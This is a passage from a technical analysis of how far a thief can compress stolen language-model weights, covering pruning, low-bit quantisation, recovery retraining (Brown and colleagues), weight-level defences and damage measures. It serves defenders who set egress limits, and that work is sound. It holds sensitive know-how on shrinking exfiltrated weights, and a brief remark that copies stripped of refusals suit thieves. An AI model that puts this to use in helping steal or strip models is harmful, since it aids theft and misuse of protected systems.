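Going below 1 bit per weight is a poor trade-off with these methods. The 1.7-billion-weight model at 1 bit has a lower perplexity than the 4-billion-weight model at 0.8 bits, in about half the space. Someone free to choose would take the smaller model and compress it less. A thief may not have that choice but can probably get free models of many sizes, and a stolen copy that is worse than those has little value.

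### Pruning and the cost of the mask

Unstructured pruning sets the least important individual weights to zero, while structured pruning removes whole rows, columns, experts or layers. Unstructured pruning does less damage for the same number of deleted weights, but the file must also include a mask, a record of which weights survive.

If a share s of the weights survives in no particular pattern, the mask needs h(s) bits per weight, where h is again the entropy of a biased coin. With b bits for each survivor, the total is

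h(s) + s × b bits per weight

| Weights removed | Mask | Total with 4-bit survivors | Total with 16-bit survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| 70% | 0.88 | 2.08 | 5.68 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.87 | 2.07 |
| 95% | 0.29 | 0.49 | 1.09 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

Deleting half the weights of a 4-bit model shrinks it by only a quarter, because the file must also include a mask recording which weights were deleted. When 90% of the weights are deleted, the mask takes more space than the surviving weights. If pruning is heavier in some layers than in others, the mask is more predictable and takes a little less space.

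Semi-structured pruning is a compromise made for speed. The common 2:4 pattern keeps two of every four weights. There are six possible pairs, so three bits per group are enough to record which two were kept. If the remaining weights are stored in 4 bits each, the total is 2.75 bits per original weight. In *UniPruning* (2025), the best of five methods using the 2:4 pattern lowered LLaMA-2-13B's average score on a set of common-sense tests from 58% to 51%.

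The best-known pruning methods for language models, SparseGPT and Wanda, date from 2023. They prune a finished model layer by layer, without retraining, and fail when they remove more than about 70% of the weights. Small improvements to this approach haven't helped much. *ROSE* (2026) refines SparseGPT and lowers the perplexity of Llama-3-8B at 80% sparsity from 203 to 172, which is still too high for the model to be useful.

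Jang and colleagues prune the model gradually while continuing to train it. Their method, BEST, scores each weight by its squared value times a running average of its squared gradient, which estimates how much the loss would rise without that weight. It ranks all the weights together, so sensitive layers keep more of theirs. It removes many weights early and fewer later, and continues training after the last removal. These are the perplexities of LLaMA-2-7B on WikiText-2, where the unpruned model has 5.47.

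| Weights removed | SparseGPT | SparseGPT, then retrained | BEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 26.02 | 7.74 | 7.52 |
| 90% | 1,514 | 13.41 | 11.60 |
| 95% | 5,619 | 18.75 | 13.48 |
| 99% | failed | 35.53 | 19.67 |

Most of the improvement over 2023 results comes from retraining, although better choices of which weights to remove, and when, become important at 95% sparsity and above. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) finds a similar gap on OPT-125M, a much smaller model from Meta. At 90% sparsity, the model's perplexity is 6,987 with SparseGPT and 79.84 with the new method, compared with 27.60 for the original model.

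Structured pruning at these levels is harder. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) tested methods at up to 99% sparsity and found that most returned models with infinite perplexity or didn't finish. The paper's own method could not prune the smaller Qwen3 models to 99% either.

A perplexity of 19.67 is much worse than 5.47. *Compression Trinity* (2026) reports a perplexity of 22.00 for the uncompressed OPT-350M, a 2022 model with 350 million weights. LLaMA-2-7B with 99% of its weights removed therefore seems to predict text about as well as a small, old model that anyone can download, though the comparison is rough because the two models divide text into tokens differently.

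Large models don't seem to have an advantage here. Qwen3-8B-Base at 95% sparsity and Qwen3-4B-Base at 90% both keep about 400 million weights, but the 4B model has the lower perplexity, 14.90 against 16.08.

On Qwen3-8B-Base, pruning can be compared directly with the sign matrices of Mei and colleagues. At about 1 bit per weight, the sign matrices have a perplexity of 11.82, while pruning has 16.08 at 1.09 bits with the remaining weights stored at 16 bits. If those weights could be rounded to 4 bits without raising perplexity, the pruned model would take 0.49 bits per weight and beat the sign matrices, which have a perplexity of 18.21 at 0.545 bits. This is plausible because 4-bit rounding usually raises perplexity only slightly, but a heavily pruned model may depend more on each remaining weight.

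These totals assume an efficiently coded mask. At 95% sparsity, Jang and colleagues measured a 6.2-fold reduction in memory, while the table implies a ratio of nearly 15. Their format uses extra space so that a GPU can find the surviving weights quickly. A file meant only for storage or transfer doesn't need this fast lookup.

### Why experiments cannot set a minimum

Experiments can show that a compression ratio is achievable, but they cannot prove a converse, which in information theory is a proof that no method can do better. One file that passes testing is enough to show that a model still works at 2 bits per weight. Proving that no 1-bit file would work requires ruling out every possible encoder, including those nobody has invented. A failed experiment counts only against the method that failed, so the best known ratio can rise with new experiments but cannot fall.

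Pruning shows how misleading a measured limit can be. For several years, papers reported sharp losses beyond 50% to 70% sparsity, and Jang and colleagues write that this led many to suspect an intrinsic limit of language models. The losses came from the researchers' choice of methods. They thought retraining large models took too much compute, so they looked only at less demanding methods that treat each layer separately. A defender who took 70% as the limit in 2023 would have been wrong by a wide margin three years later.

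Low-bit quantisation is also still improving. *Q-Strata* (2026) cut the perplexity of Mixtral at 1.75 bits from 25.20 to 12.14 by dividing the bits better among the parts of the model. In the same year, Mei and colleagues lowered the perplexity of the smallest Qwen3 model at 1 bit from 27.56 to 22.96 without changing the file format or the number of bits.

At 4 bits, by contrast, little has changed since 2023. Many groups with strong commercial incentives have searched for something better, and the remaining gains are fractions of a bit. The WaterSIC analysis provides an independent reason to expect this, at least for methods that quantise one layer at a time. It would therefore be a considerable surprise if a post-training method did at 1 bit what current ones do at 4, though the strength of that forecast depends on how widely people have searched.

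Researchers have looked mainly for compressed models that run fast and take little compute to produce. A format that takes an hour to unpack has almost no commercial use, and few academic groups can afford to retrain a model with hundreds of billions of weights. If the best results stop improving under these constraints, that is weak evidence about what is possible without them, and a well-funded thief would face neither constraint.

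A theorem has to hold for every future compression method, but a defender only has to consider the methods that exist at the time of the theft, because a thief must compress the weights before copying them. The defender could therefore rely on the best compression measured so far, plus a generous margin, for a year or two and then revise the estimate. The margin has to cover unpublished methods as well as published ones, and no experiment can determine how large it should be.

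## The view that an attacker who retrains can go far lower

In January 2026, Brown, Rivera, Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that a thief who retrains the copied model can use a much smaller file than ordinary compression produces. Engineers normally compress a model to make it cheaper to run, so the result has to work as soon as someone loads it. A thief can accept a copy that works badly at first if further training makes it useful again.

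This recovery training has more freedom than quantisation-aware training, which must end with weights that still fit the compressed format. After copying the file, the thief can expand the weights to 16 bits each and let training change them to any value. The final model can be as large as the original, even if the copied file was a sixteenth of the size. The training text also adds information that was never in the file.

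Brown and colleagues say weights can be compressed 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs". In an earlier version of the paper, *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, presented at a 2024 workshop, Brown and Mazeika had claimed up to 16 times. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, compressing it 16 times leaves 1 bit per weight, and compressing it 100 times leaves 0.16 bits.

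### Recovery of a model with 1.5 billion weights

The main experiment used Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba. Brown and colleagues compressed it lossily to three sizes, then trained each compressed copy on 1 billion tokens, first of general text and then of instructions paired with answers. Alibaba had trained the original on about 7 trillion tokens, so this retraining used roughly 0.014% as much text.

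The results are compared with those of AQLM, a 2024 method that stores groups of weights as sums of codebook vectors. Log loss is measured in nats per token on C4, a collection of web pages.

| Bits per weight | Ratio to 16-bit original | MMLU after recovery | Log loss after recovery | MMLU, AQLM | Log loss, AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5% | 3.28 | – | – |
| 2.03 | 7.9 | 55.5% | 3.33 | 50.7% | 3.65 |
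| 1.15 | 13.9 | 54.9% | 3.69 | 23.5% | 6.39 |
| 0.58 | 27.6 | 48.4% | 4.27 | 24.1% | 8.49 |

At 1.15 bits per weight, the recovered model lost only 1.6 points on MMLU, while AQLM's version did no better than guessing. Even at 0.58 bits, where the file would take about 110 MB instead of 3 GB, the recovered model kept about three-quarters of the original's margin over chance.

As a control, Brown and colleagues gave the same training to a network with random weights. It scored 25.6% on MMLU, which is chance level, and had a log loss of 6.07. A billion tokens are therefore far too few to train such a model from scratch, and the compressed file must have contained most of the recovered model's abilities. The control doesn't show how many of the correct answers came from the file and how many from the new text, because a damaged model can learn from text much faster than a random one. That distinction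 matters for theory, but a thief could use the recovered model either way.

The MMLU scores make the recovery look more complete than it was. At 1.15 bits the log loss rose by 0.41 nats, so the perplexity was about 1.5 times the original's, and at 0.58 bits it was 2.7 times. Some of the increase may come from the instruction examples, which don't resemble web pages, but the 2.03-bit copy had the same training and its log loss rose by only 0.05. Most of the damage at 1.15 bits therefore seems to come from compression. Brown and colleagues describe this result as 16-fold compression without a loss of downstream performance. The ratio was 13.9, and MMLU was the only downstream test.

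### A larger model with less training

Brown and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2-7B, with only 50 million tokens of recovery training.

| Bits per weight | Ratio to 16-bit original | MMLU after recovery | Log loss after recovery | MMLU, AQLM | Log loss, AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5% | 2.55 | – | – |
| 3.01 | 5.3 | 65.5% | 2.81 | 65.6% | 2.74 |
| 2.26 | 7.1 | 61.2% | 3.16 | 60.3% | 3.28 |
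| 1.52 | 10.5 | 48.5% | 3.22 | 34.0% | 3.37 |

These results are much weaker. At 1.52 bits the model lost 22 points, nearly half of its margin over chance, even though it was compressed less than the smaller model was in the best-known result. At 3.01 bits, AQLM did slightly better without any recovery training.

The 7B model's scores probably reflect its small budget for recovery training rather than a limit for models of this size. It received a twentieth of the tokens that the 1.5B model did, despite having nearly five times as many weights, so it had only about 1% as many tokens per weight. A thief who could run a stolen frontier model could do far more training than that. But nobody has published the 7B experiment with a larger budget, so the good result at around 1 bit comes from a single model with 1.5 billion weights.

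Going from 2.26 to 1.52 bits hardly changed the 7B model's log loss but lowered its MMLU score by almost 13 points. In the smaller model, the pattern was reversed between 2.03 and 1.15 bits. Neither measure alone is therefore a good guide to what a recovered copy can do. One possible reason for the difference is that training restores general fluency quickly but can restore only the facts that appear in the training text, as the counting argument implies.

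In the two tables, the 7B model at 1.52 bits takes up about 1.3 GB and scores 48.5% on MMLU, while the 1.5B model at 2.03 bits takes up less than 0.4 GB and scores 55.5%. Anyone can download the smaller model for free, so judging by this test, a stolen 7B copy compressed that far would be worth very little to a thief.

### How much retraining adds

The comparison with AQLM exaggerates the advantage of retraining at 1 bit, because ordinary compression has improved. Mei and colleagues refined the sign matrices of *NanoQuant* (Chong, Kim and colleagues, 2026), and a model compressed this way can run immediately. At about 1 bit, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B have 1.7 to 1.8 times their original perplexity on Wikipedia text. The recovered Qwen2-1.5B, at 1.15 bits, has 1.5 times its original perplexity on web pages. The models and test texts differ, but the gap is clearly much smaller than the one between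 54.9% and 23.5% in the table.

Results at about 2 bits per weight allow a closer comparison. WaterSIC, calibrated and tuned on a broad mixture of text, multiplied the C4 perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B by 1.36. Recovery training multiplied the perplexity of Qwen2-1.5B by only 1.05 at almost the same rate, and by 1.5 at 1.15 bits. If the two models are about equally hard to compress, retraining saved somewhat less than one bit per weight here, which would still nearly halve a 2-bit file.

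No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes compressing a model's answers so that companies can set stricter egress limits, on the grounds that weights are generally harder to compress than text. It cites Brown and Mazeika's research on more compressible weights in a footnote but does not test their results.

The general idea has support despite the lack of replications. In the pruning experiments of Jang and colleagues, retraining repaired most of the damage even though the removed weights had to stay at zero, a restriction that a thief could drop.

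### The claim of more than 100 times

The lowest rate at which Brown and colleagues report an MMLU score is 0.58 bits per weight, a compression ratio of 28. They assumed a ratio of 32 when estimating how much time compression would save a thief. They also compressed models of several sizes and calculated the mean squared error between the original and compressed weights. Because this error stayed very low for Llama-3-70B down to 0.1 bits per weight, they infer that a much higher ratio, 160, "may be possible". They did not run full evaluations on any Llama 3 model because they lacked the computing resources.

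This is hard to reconcile with rate-distortion theory if the weights are anything like independent Gaussian numbers, since even a perfect code must lose 87% of their variance at 0.1 bits per weight. Either Llama-3-70B's weights have an extraordinary amount of structure, or a "very low" error can still mean that most of the variance is gone.

The second explanation is more likely, because Brown and colleagues define the error as a plain mean square and do not mention dividing it by the variance of the weights. Replacing every weight with zero produces an error equal to that variance, so a model with small weights has a small error however badly it is compressed.

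Larger models do tend to have smaller weights. Before training, engineers draw the weights at random and usually make them smaller in wider networks, so that the sums in each layer don't grow. According to *Pangu Ultra* (2025), language models widely start with a variance of

σ² = 2/(5d)

where d is the width of the network, the length of the list of numbers passed between layers. Llama-3-8B has a width of 4,096 and Llama-3-70B a width of 8,192. Under this rule their starting variances would be about 0.0001 and 0.00005. A 70B model with every weight set to zero would then have a mean squared error of only 0.00005, half that of an 8B model treated in the same way.

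Meta may have used a different rule, and training changes the weights. In *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight*, Ye, Tian and colleagues (2025) plotted samples of trained weights from Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. They found that the 8B model's weights were clustered more tightly around zero, but they did not examine the 70B model. A factor of two may also be too small to explain the whole difference, which Brown and colleagues call striking.

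They saw a more gradual version of the same pattern in Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, where the error fell as the models grew. They found this surprising, because an average over weights shouldn't depend on how many there are. But the average does depend on how large the weights are. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), which describes an earlier EleutherAI model, gives the same starting rule for most of that model's layers. If Pythia's weights also shrink with width, that alone would explain the trend.

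Dividing the error by the size of the weights removes this effect. *CurveTQ* (2026) reports such relative errors, weighted by how much each weight affects its layer's output. At about 2 bits per weight, QTIP, a trellis method, had an error of 10.25% for Qwen3-4B and 10.41% for Qwen3-32B. The paper's own method, at 2.29 bits, had errors of 8.01% and 8.04%. On this measure, Qwen3-32B was no easier to compress than Qwen3-4B, although it is eight times as large.

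Llama-3-70B doesn't look unusually easy to compress at higher bit rates either. *The Uniqueness of LLaMA3-70B Series with Per-Channel Quantization* (2024) examined 8-bit rounding in four Llama models. In its later layers, Llama-3-70B's errors were similar to the other models'. In its first layers, a few very large weights forced a much coarser rounding grid, and the errors were 10 to 100 times larger.

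Such outliers could make even a relative error misleading. If a few weights accounted for most of the variance, a compressor could store those accurately and discard the rest, and the total error would be small. The model could still be useless, because most of its computation depends on the discarded weights.

Weight error is a poor predictor of a model's behaviour at low bit rates. *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem* (2024) used the relative errors of individual layers to predict the perplexity of compressed Llama models. The predictions were close above about 3 bits per weight but diverged from the measured values below that. In the *CurveTQ* experiments, methods with lower weight error did not consistently have lower perplexity even at 2 bits. There is no basis for predicting perplexity from weight error at 0.1 bits.

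None of this refutes the broader claim that large models tolerate more compression. *An empirical study of LLaMA3 quantization* (2024) tested the models' behaviour instead of their weights, and found that performance fell more slowly for Llama-3-70B than for the 8B model as the number of bits decreased. The lowest setting in that study used BiLLM at a nominal 1.1 bits per weight, which is about 2.9 bits once all the overhead is counted, so the study has no evidence for anything close to 0.1 bits per weight.

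### Working models at 0.1 bits

Two papers from Samsung Research test how language models behave at 0.1 bits per weight. *LittleBit* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used a sign-matrix format like NanoQuant's and trained the compressed model to imitate the original's predictions. *LittleBit-2* (Lee and Kim) kept the format but chose better starting values for the signs, which made training more stable.

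On Llama-3-8B, the newer method reached a WikiText-2 perplexity of 11.53 at 1 bit per weight, 14.01 at 0.55 bits and 23.74 at 0.1 bits. The linearity-theorem paper reports a perplexity of about 5.6 for the uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative. The log loss at 0.1 bits is therefore roughly 1.4 nats higher than that of the uncompressed model.

The largest model that Lee and Kim report at 0.1 bits is Google's Gemma-3-27B. It had a perplexity of 16.38 and averaged 47% on five common-sense and reasoning tests, where guessing scores about 35%. Llama-3.1-8B, which is free to download, scores 69% on the same tests without compression, so it would be more useful to a thief than the compressed 27B model.

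The files are also larger than they would be if every weight took 0.1 bits. Lee, Kim and colleagues report that Llama-2-13B shrank to just under 0.9 GB, a compression ratio of nearly 31 instead of 160. At 0.1 bits each, its 13 billion weights would take 0.16 GB, so most of the file must be parts that the method leaves at higher precision, probably the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. The whole model averages about half a bit per weight, although this overhead would matter less in a much larger model.

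These experiments only approximate what Brown and colleagues propose. The training takes place before the file is finished, with the original model as teacher, and the weights have to stay in the sign format throughout. Someone who expanded the finished file to 16 bits and trained it further could presumably improve it, but it is unknown by how much, or how a model thirty or more times larger than Gemma-3-27B would respond. A ratio of 160 remains untested on the models that companies most want to protect, but in the closest experiments the damage at 0.1 bits was severe.

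Brown and colleagues' own retraining experiments on Pythia are inconclusive here. They write that performance declines smoothly until a sharp bend at around 0.1 bits per weight, but they describe the graph for the smallest model, which has 70 million weights, as bending at 0.5 to 0.6 bits. They found the trend less clear for the larger models.

### Training models to resist compression

A developer could also try to make the weights themselves harder to compress. Correlated rows make a weight matrix easier to compress, so Brown and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100 million tokens with a penalty for such correlations. They added to the usual training loss the quantity

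Σ C_ij², summed over all pairs of different rows i and j

where C_ij is the covariance between row i and row j. The penalty is zero only if no two rows are correlated.

The effect was small and noisy. The model became 3 to 10% harder to compress, with the largest and most consistent increases at low rates. If that means 3 to 10% more bits for the same error, a 125 GB copy of a trillion-weight model would grow to between 129 and 138 GB. The measurement was again squared error in the weights, so it doesn't show whether a thief who retrained would notice any difference.

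Rate-distortion theory suggests that a developer can't make weights much harder to compress by removing correlations between them. Doing so can at most raise the number of bits needed per weight to that of independent Gaussian numbers, and trained weights are already close to Gaussian. To go further, the developer would have to make the model's behaviour more sensitive to small errors in its weights, which would also interfere with the ordinary 4-bit and 8-bit compression that makes the model cheaper to serve.

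## What a compressed copy must preserve to be useful

The four views disagree partly because they use different measures of damage, and the same compressed file can look nearly intact by one measure and useless by another. Lifar and colleagues minimise the error in each layer's output, the counting argument uses the number of missing facts, and most experiments report perplexity and benchmark scores. Brown and colleagues based their highest ratio, 160, on squared error in the weights.

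### Errors in weights and layer outputs

Squared error in the weights is the easiest measure to compute, but it can change when the model's behaviour doesn't. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a matrix A and then by a matrix B, as happens inside attention layers. Multiplying every weight in A by 10 and dividing every weight in B by 10 leaves the output unchanged. If a compressor makes the same relative errors as before, though, the squared error in A is 100 times as large. Dividing each matrix's squared error by the variance of its weights fixes this, but the measure still treats all weights as equally important.

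*ThinkBit* shows that the error in a compressed model's weights can be a misleading measure of how well the model works. Its 2-bit format stores a small integer for each weight and a scale factor for every 128 weights. In one experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, the integers stayed fixed while training adjusted the scale factors (and a few other constants) to match the original model's predictions. WikiText-2 perplexity fell from 46.91 to 19.46, compared with 16.67 for the original, even though the relative squared error in the weights rose slightly, from 38.6% to 39.3%. Scale factors chosen to fit the weights as closely as possible would have reduced that error to 27.7%.

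Layer-output error accounts for the inputs but not for the rest of the network, which may amplify or cancel an error. *ThinkBit* also measured the outputs of the model's blocks, each of which combines an attention layer with a feed-forward layer.

| Qwen3-1.7B at about 2 bits | Error of a block given correct inputs | Error with all blocks compressed | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
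| After rounding | 7.9% | 21.4% | 1.30 |
| After training the scale factors | 9.4% | 28.2% | 0.57 |
| After training the integers too | 12.2% | 37.3% | 0.37 |

Each stage of training made the blocks less accurate and the model's final predictions more accurate.

### From weight error to KL divergence

KL divergence measures the change in predictions directly. For small changes in the weights, it is approximately a weighted squared error. Let w be the weights, δ the change in them, and p(y | x) the probability that the original model gives to token y after text x. The logarithm of the new probability is approximately

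log p(y | x) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g contains the first derivatives of log p(y | x) with respect to the weights, and H the second derivatives. The KL divergence is the average drop in log-probability when y follows the original model's own predictions:

KL ≈ −E[g]ᵀδ − ½ δᵀE[H]δ

The probabilities add up to 1 for any weights. Differentiating Σ p(y | x) = 1 once gives Σ p g = 0, so E[g] is zero. Differentiating again gives Σ p (H + ggᵀ) = 0, so E[H] equals −E[ggᵀ]. Therefore

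KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, with F = E[ggᵀ]

F is the Fisher information matrix. Its diagonal entries measure how sensitive the predictions are to each weight, and the other entries measure how changes in two weights reinforce or cancel each other.

The two simpler measures are special cases of this formula. If F were a multiple of the identity matrix, the KL divergence would be proportional to the squared error in the weights. For an error E in a single matrix, *ThinkBit* uses the approximation ½ tr(G E Σ Eᵀ), where Σ describes the layer's inputs as before and G describes how sensitive the model's loss is to each layer output. If all outputs matter equally, this is proportional to the layer-output error.

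Compressors have to simplify F because it is enormous. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights, so its part of F alone has about 280 trillion entries. Lifar and colleagues note that it is only feasible to store an approximation.

The formula also requires δ to be small, but compression to 1 bit changes the weights by about half their typical size. The formula can fail when δ is this large, as in a model with a single weight w that answers "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). If w = 2.2, that probability is 90% and F = 0.09.

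| Change in w | KL from the formula | True KL |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.0018 | 0.0019 |
| −4 | 0.72 | 1.45 |
| +4 | 0.72 | 0.30 |

The formula is almost right for the small change, but it is too high or too low by a factor of two or more for the large ones.

For real networks, Gao and colleagues derive their version by assuming the copy gives every answer nearly the same probability as the original, which a badly damaged copy doesn't. Most practical versions also leave out the terms that link different layers, so they can't account for one layer cancelling another's errors, as seems to have happened in *ThinkBit*.

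Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, tested a version of the formula that keeps only the diagonal of F, rounding the models' intermediate results instead of their weights. Rounding damaged the models' ability to retrieve information from the prompt far more than random noise of the same size did, although the formula predicts equal damage. The difference arose because rounding turned all the small values into zero, which removed part of the signal.

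At very low rates, a model may also fail in ways that formulas assuming small errors don't describe. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) examines fact recall, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, and reports that the signal weakens at 4 bits, while the computation itself breaks down at 2 bits. The experiments used GPTQ, and better methods keep 2-bit models working, so the rate at which the computation breaks down depends on the compressor.

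### Perplexity, benchmarks and changed answers

KL divergence counts every change in the predictions as damage, even a harmless one such as preferring "big" to "large". It is also an average over tokens, so it can be low even when the copy makes mistakes at the few tokens on which a long solution depends.

Perplexity depends only on the probability a model gives to the token that actually came next. The fully trained 2-bit Qwen3-1.7B in *ThinkBit* had a perplexity of 16.54, slightly better than the original's 16.67, partly because its training text included Wikipedia. Yet it solved only 43.0% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 91.2% for the original. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, perplexity rose by similar amounts in two models, 44.7% and 47.6%, but the first lost 3.6% of the definitions it had known and the second lost 43.6%.

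Perplexity is still useful for comparing compressed versions of one model. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that for 33 of 34 pairs of versions, it correctly predicted which would lose more factual knowledge, but the size of the loss was harder to predict.

Many benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, on which a model only has to rate the right answer above a few others. *ThinkBit* compared versions of Qwen3-1.7B made with different stages of the method left out. Their averages on seven such tests ranged only from 53.7% to 54.8%, while their MATH-500 scores ranged from 28.4% to 43.0%. The mismatch between MMLU and log loss in Brown and colleagues' experiments is another reason not to rely on a single score.

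A compressed model can keep the same score while many of its answers change. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, applied 11 compression methods to three models with 8 to 9 billion weights each. Mild compression, such as rounding to 4 bits, had little effect on overall accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame. Yet 22% to 35% of the answers that had been right became wrong, which means that many wrong answers must have become right. *Saying, Not Knowing* cites a similar result by Hua and colleagues, who tested 50 quantised models for social bias. Up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased while the average score stayed the same.

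A developer might worry about such changes because customers expect consistent behaviour, but a thief only needs the copy to answer enough questions correctly, even if they aren't the same ones the original gets right.

### Rare facts

*Saying, Not Knowing* tested 27 models with 0.35 to 14 billion weights on 429 rare English words. Each model wrote sentences containing a word and, separately, defined it. The most compressed versions nominally use about 2.6 bits per weight, although *ThinkBit* reports 3.62 bits per weight for a whole Qwen3-1.7B file of this type. At this setting, every model with fewer than 2 billion weights lost 20% to 67% of its definitions. One of them defined "dirge" correctly at 16 bits per weight but, after compression, wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". Small models also lost more rare words than common ones. Most models above 3 billion weights kept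 nearly all their definitions.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu found a similar pattern in answers to factual questions. Rounding intermediate results to 4 bits raised perplexity by 6–16% and cut the number of correct answers by 10–23%. Facts that no other tested model got right disappeared six to eight times as often as facts they all got right. The experiment did not compress the weights, but random noise of the same size removed the same kind of facts, so errors in the weights may well do so too.

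Wu and colleagues found the opposite on PopQA. After they removed 5% of the layers from Llama-3.1-8B, it lost 19% of its correct answers about obscure entities but 38–40% of those about better-known ones. This may be because many of its few correct answers about obscure entities were easy to guess. The pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions. Rare facts may therefore not always be lost first, particularly in models above 3 billion weights. At 4 and 8 bits, the losses are modest. *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025) reports that recall fell more in smaller models and occasionally improved.

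### Reasoning, long inputs and agent tasks

Small errors add up over long tasks. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time. If its accuracy per step drops to 98%, which a test of single steps would show as a loss of one percentage point, that figure falls to 13%.

In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) used GPTQ to compress two Qwen3 models from 16 bits per weight to a nominal 2 bits, and let them reason for up to 32,000 tokens per question.

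| Test | 32B, 16 bits | 32B, 2 bits | 8B, 16 bits | 8B, 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 94.8% | 94.4% | 94.3% | 85.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.8% | 93.3% | 96.1% | 52.7% |
| MATH-500 | 93.0% | 65.0% | 92.4% | 17.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science) | 66.2% | 42.9% | 59.1% | 17.2% |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 70.0% | 16.7% | – | – |

The larger model seems almost undamaged on the easy tests, but it lost more than three-quarters of its score on AIME. In many failures, the models repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens, or found an answer and then kept checking it. The 8B model finished its reasoning on only 24% of the MATH-500 problems.

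Pruning can have a similar effect. *UniComp* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, pruned with Wanda, kept 84% of its original performance on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning tests. The knowledge tests were multiple-choice, so they may not have detected many of the facts the model lost.

*Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared abilities across 293 compressed versions of Qwen3 and Llama-3 models. It measured loss as −ln(a), where a is accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores zero. By its formula for Qwen3, going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies this loss by 1.37 for reasoning and 1.25 for recall. For Llama-3, the factors are nearly equal (1.47 and 1.45). At 2 bits, reasoning collapsed in every model, but models with at least 4 billion weights could still recall facts if the quantiser used small groups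 of weights and enough calibration text.

These experiments also used GPTQ, and *ThinkBit* got much better results from files of a similar size. The last stage of its training used complete examples of long reasoning.

| Model | Bits per weight, whole file | MMLU, original and compressed | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.42 | 55.5% → 47.0% | 91.2% → 73.0% | 41.4% → 12.3% |
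| Qwen3-8B | 2.03 | 73.0% → 64.8% | 96.9% → 92.2% | 71.2% → 46.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.03 | 77.1% → 70.5% | 97.5% → 94.8% | 73.6% → 57.7% |

The originals are 16-bit models. At 14 billion weights, MATH-500 fell by less than MMLU, so compression does not always harm reasoning more than knowledge. Scores still fell most on the hardest problems. The reasoning examples made a considerable difference. Without them, the 14B model scored 46.5% on AIME and the 1.7B model only 1.0%, in files of the same size. What a compressed model loses therefore depends partly on what it is trained on afterwards, which supports the idea behind recovery training.

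There is much less evidence on agent tasks, in which a model uses software over many steps. *ThinkBit* includes a test of multi-turn conversations that require the model to call functions. The original Qwen3-14B scored 40.8%, and a 2.03-bit version trained without the reasoning examples scored 32.0%. The compressed version nearly matched the original on GSM8K, scoring 87.7% against 88.2%. The loss on function calling could be larger in much longer tasks, such as a day of programming work.

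Evidence on long inputs is also thin. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that scores fell by 8–15% on questions about documents of up to 8,000 tokens, and by at most 6% on questions about short passages. Again, they had rounded the intermediate results, not the weights. The 2-bit Kimi-K2.5, whose weights were compressed, lost only a little on very long inputs.

### A measure of damage for thieves

A thief needs a capable model, which doesn't have to behave like the original. Let s(ŵ) be the score of a copy with weights ŵ on the tasks that the thief cares about, and let t be the lowest acceptable score. A suitable distortion measure is

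d(ŵ) = max(0, t − s(ŵ))

The threshold measure is zero for any copy that reaches the threshold, whatever else has changed. The compressed Qwen3-14B in *ThinkBit* scored 59.8% on the programming test HumanEval, compared with 57.3% for the original. The difference is probably due to chance. All the changed predictions would count as damage under KL divergence, but none do under the threshold measure.

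The loss of refusals is a more important example. Li points out that refusals can hide tens of percentage points of a model's factual knowledge. A copy that no longer refuses would be further from the original by KL divergence but more useful to many thieves.

If every copy that meets a fidelity requirement also scores at least t, then requiring only a score of at least t cannot take more bits, because any code that meets the fidelity requirement also meets this threshold. It may take far fewer, because copies that behave quite differently from the original can also meet the threshold.

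A guarantee based on fidelity can require much more than a useful copy needs. By Pinsker's inequality, a copy's success rate on a task is at most √(K/2) lower than the original's, where K is the KL divergence in nats over the whole answer. Guaranteeing a loss of at most five percentage points this way requires K to be at most 0.005, or 0.000005 nats per token for a 1,000-token answer. The 2-bit Qwen3-1.7B has a KL divergence of 0.37 per token on Wikipedia text, tens of thousands of times that limit, but it still solved 43% of the MATH-500 problems.

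The threshold must be higher than what a thief can get without stealing, since otherwise the required rate is zero. In *ThinkBit*, a version of the freely available Qwen3-4B with about 5 bits per weight took 2.5 GB and scored 65.3% on AIME, while the compressed 14B model took 3.74 GB and scored 57.7%. If the 14B model had been secret, a thief interested in competition mathematics would have gained nothing from this copy.

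Nobody appears to have computed R(D) for a threshold of this kind. The standard theory applies when distortion is an average over symbols, but a model's score depends on all its weights together and can only be found by running the model. Calculating R(D) would also require a probability distribution for the weights and a search over every possible way of replacing them, in a space with billions of dimensions.

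A lower bound would be just as difficult to establish, because we would have to prove that no file of a given size can produce a sufficiently capable model. The counting argument provides such a proof for facts, but not for reasoning or programming.

### Experiments that would settle the question

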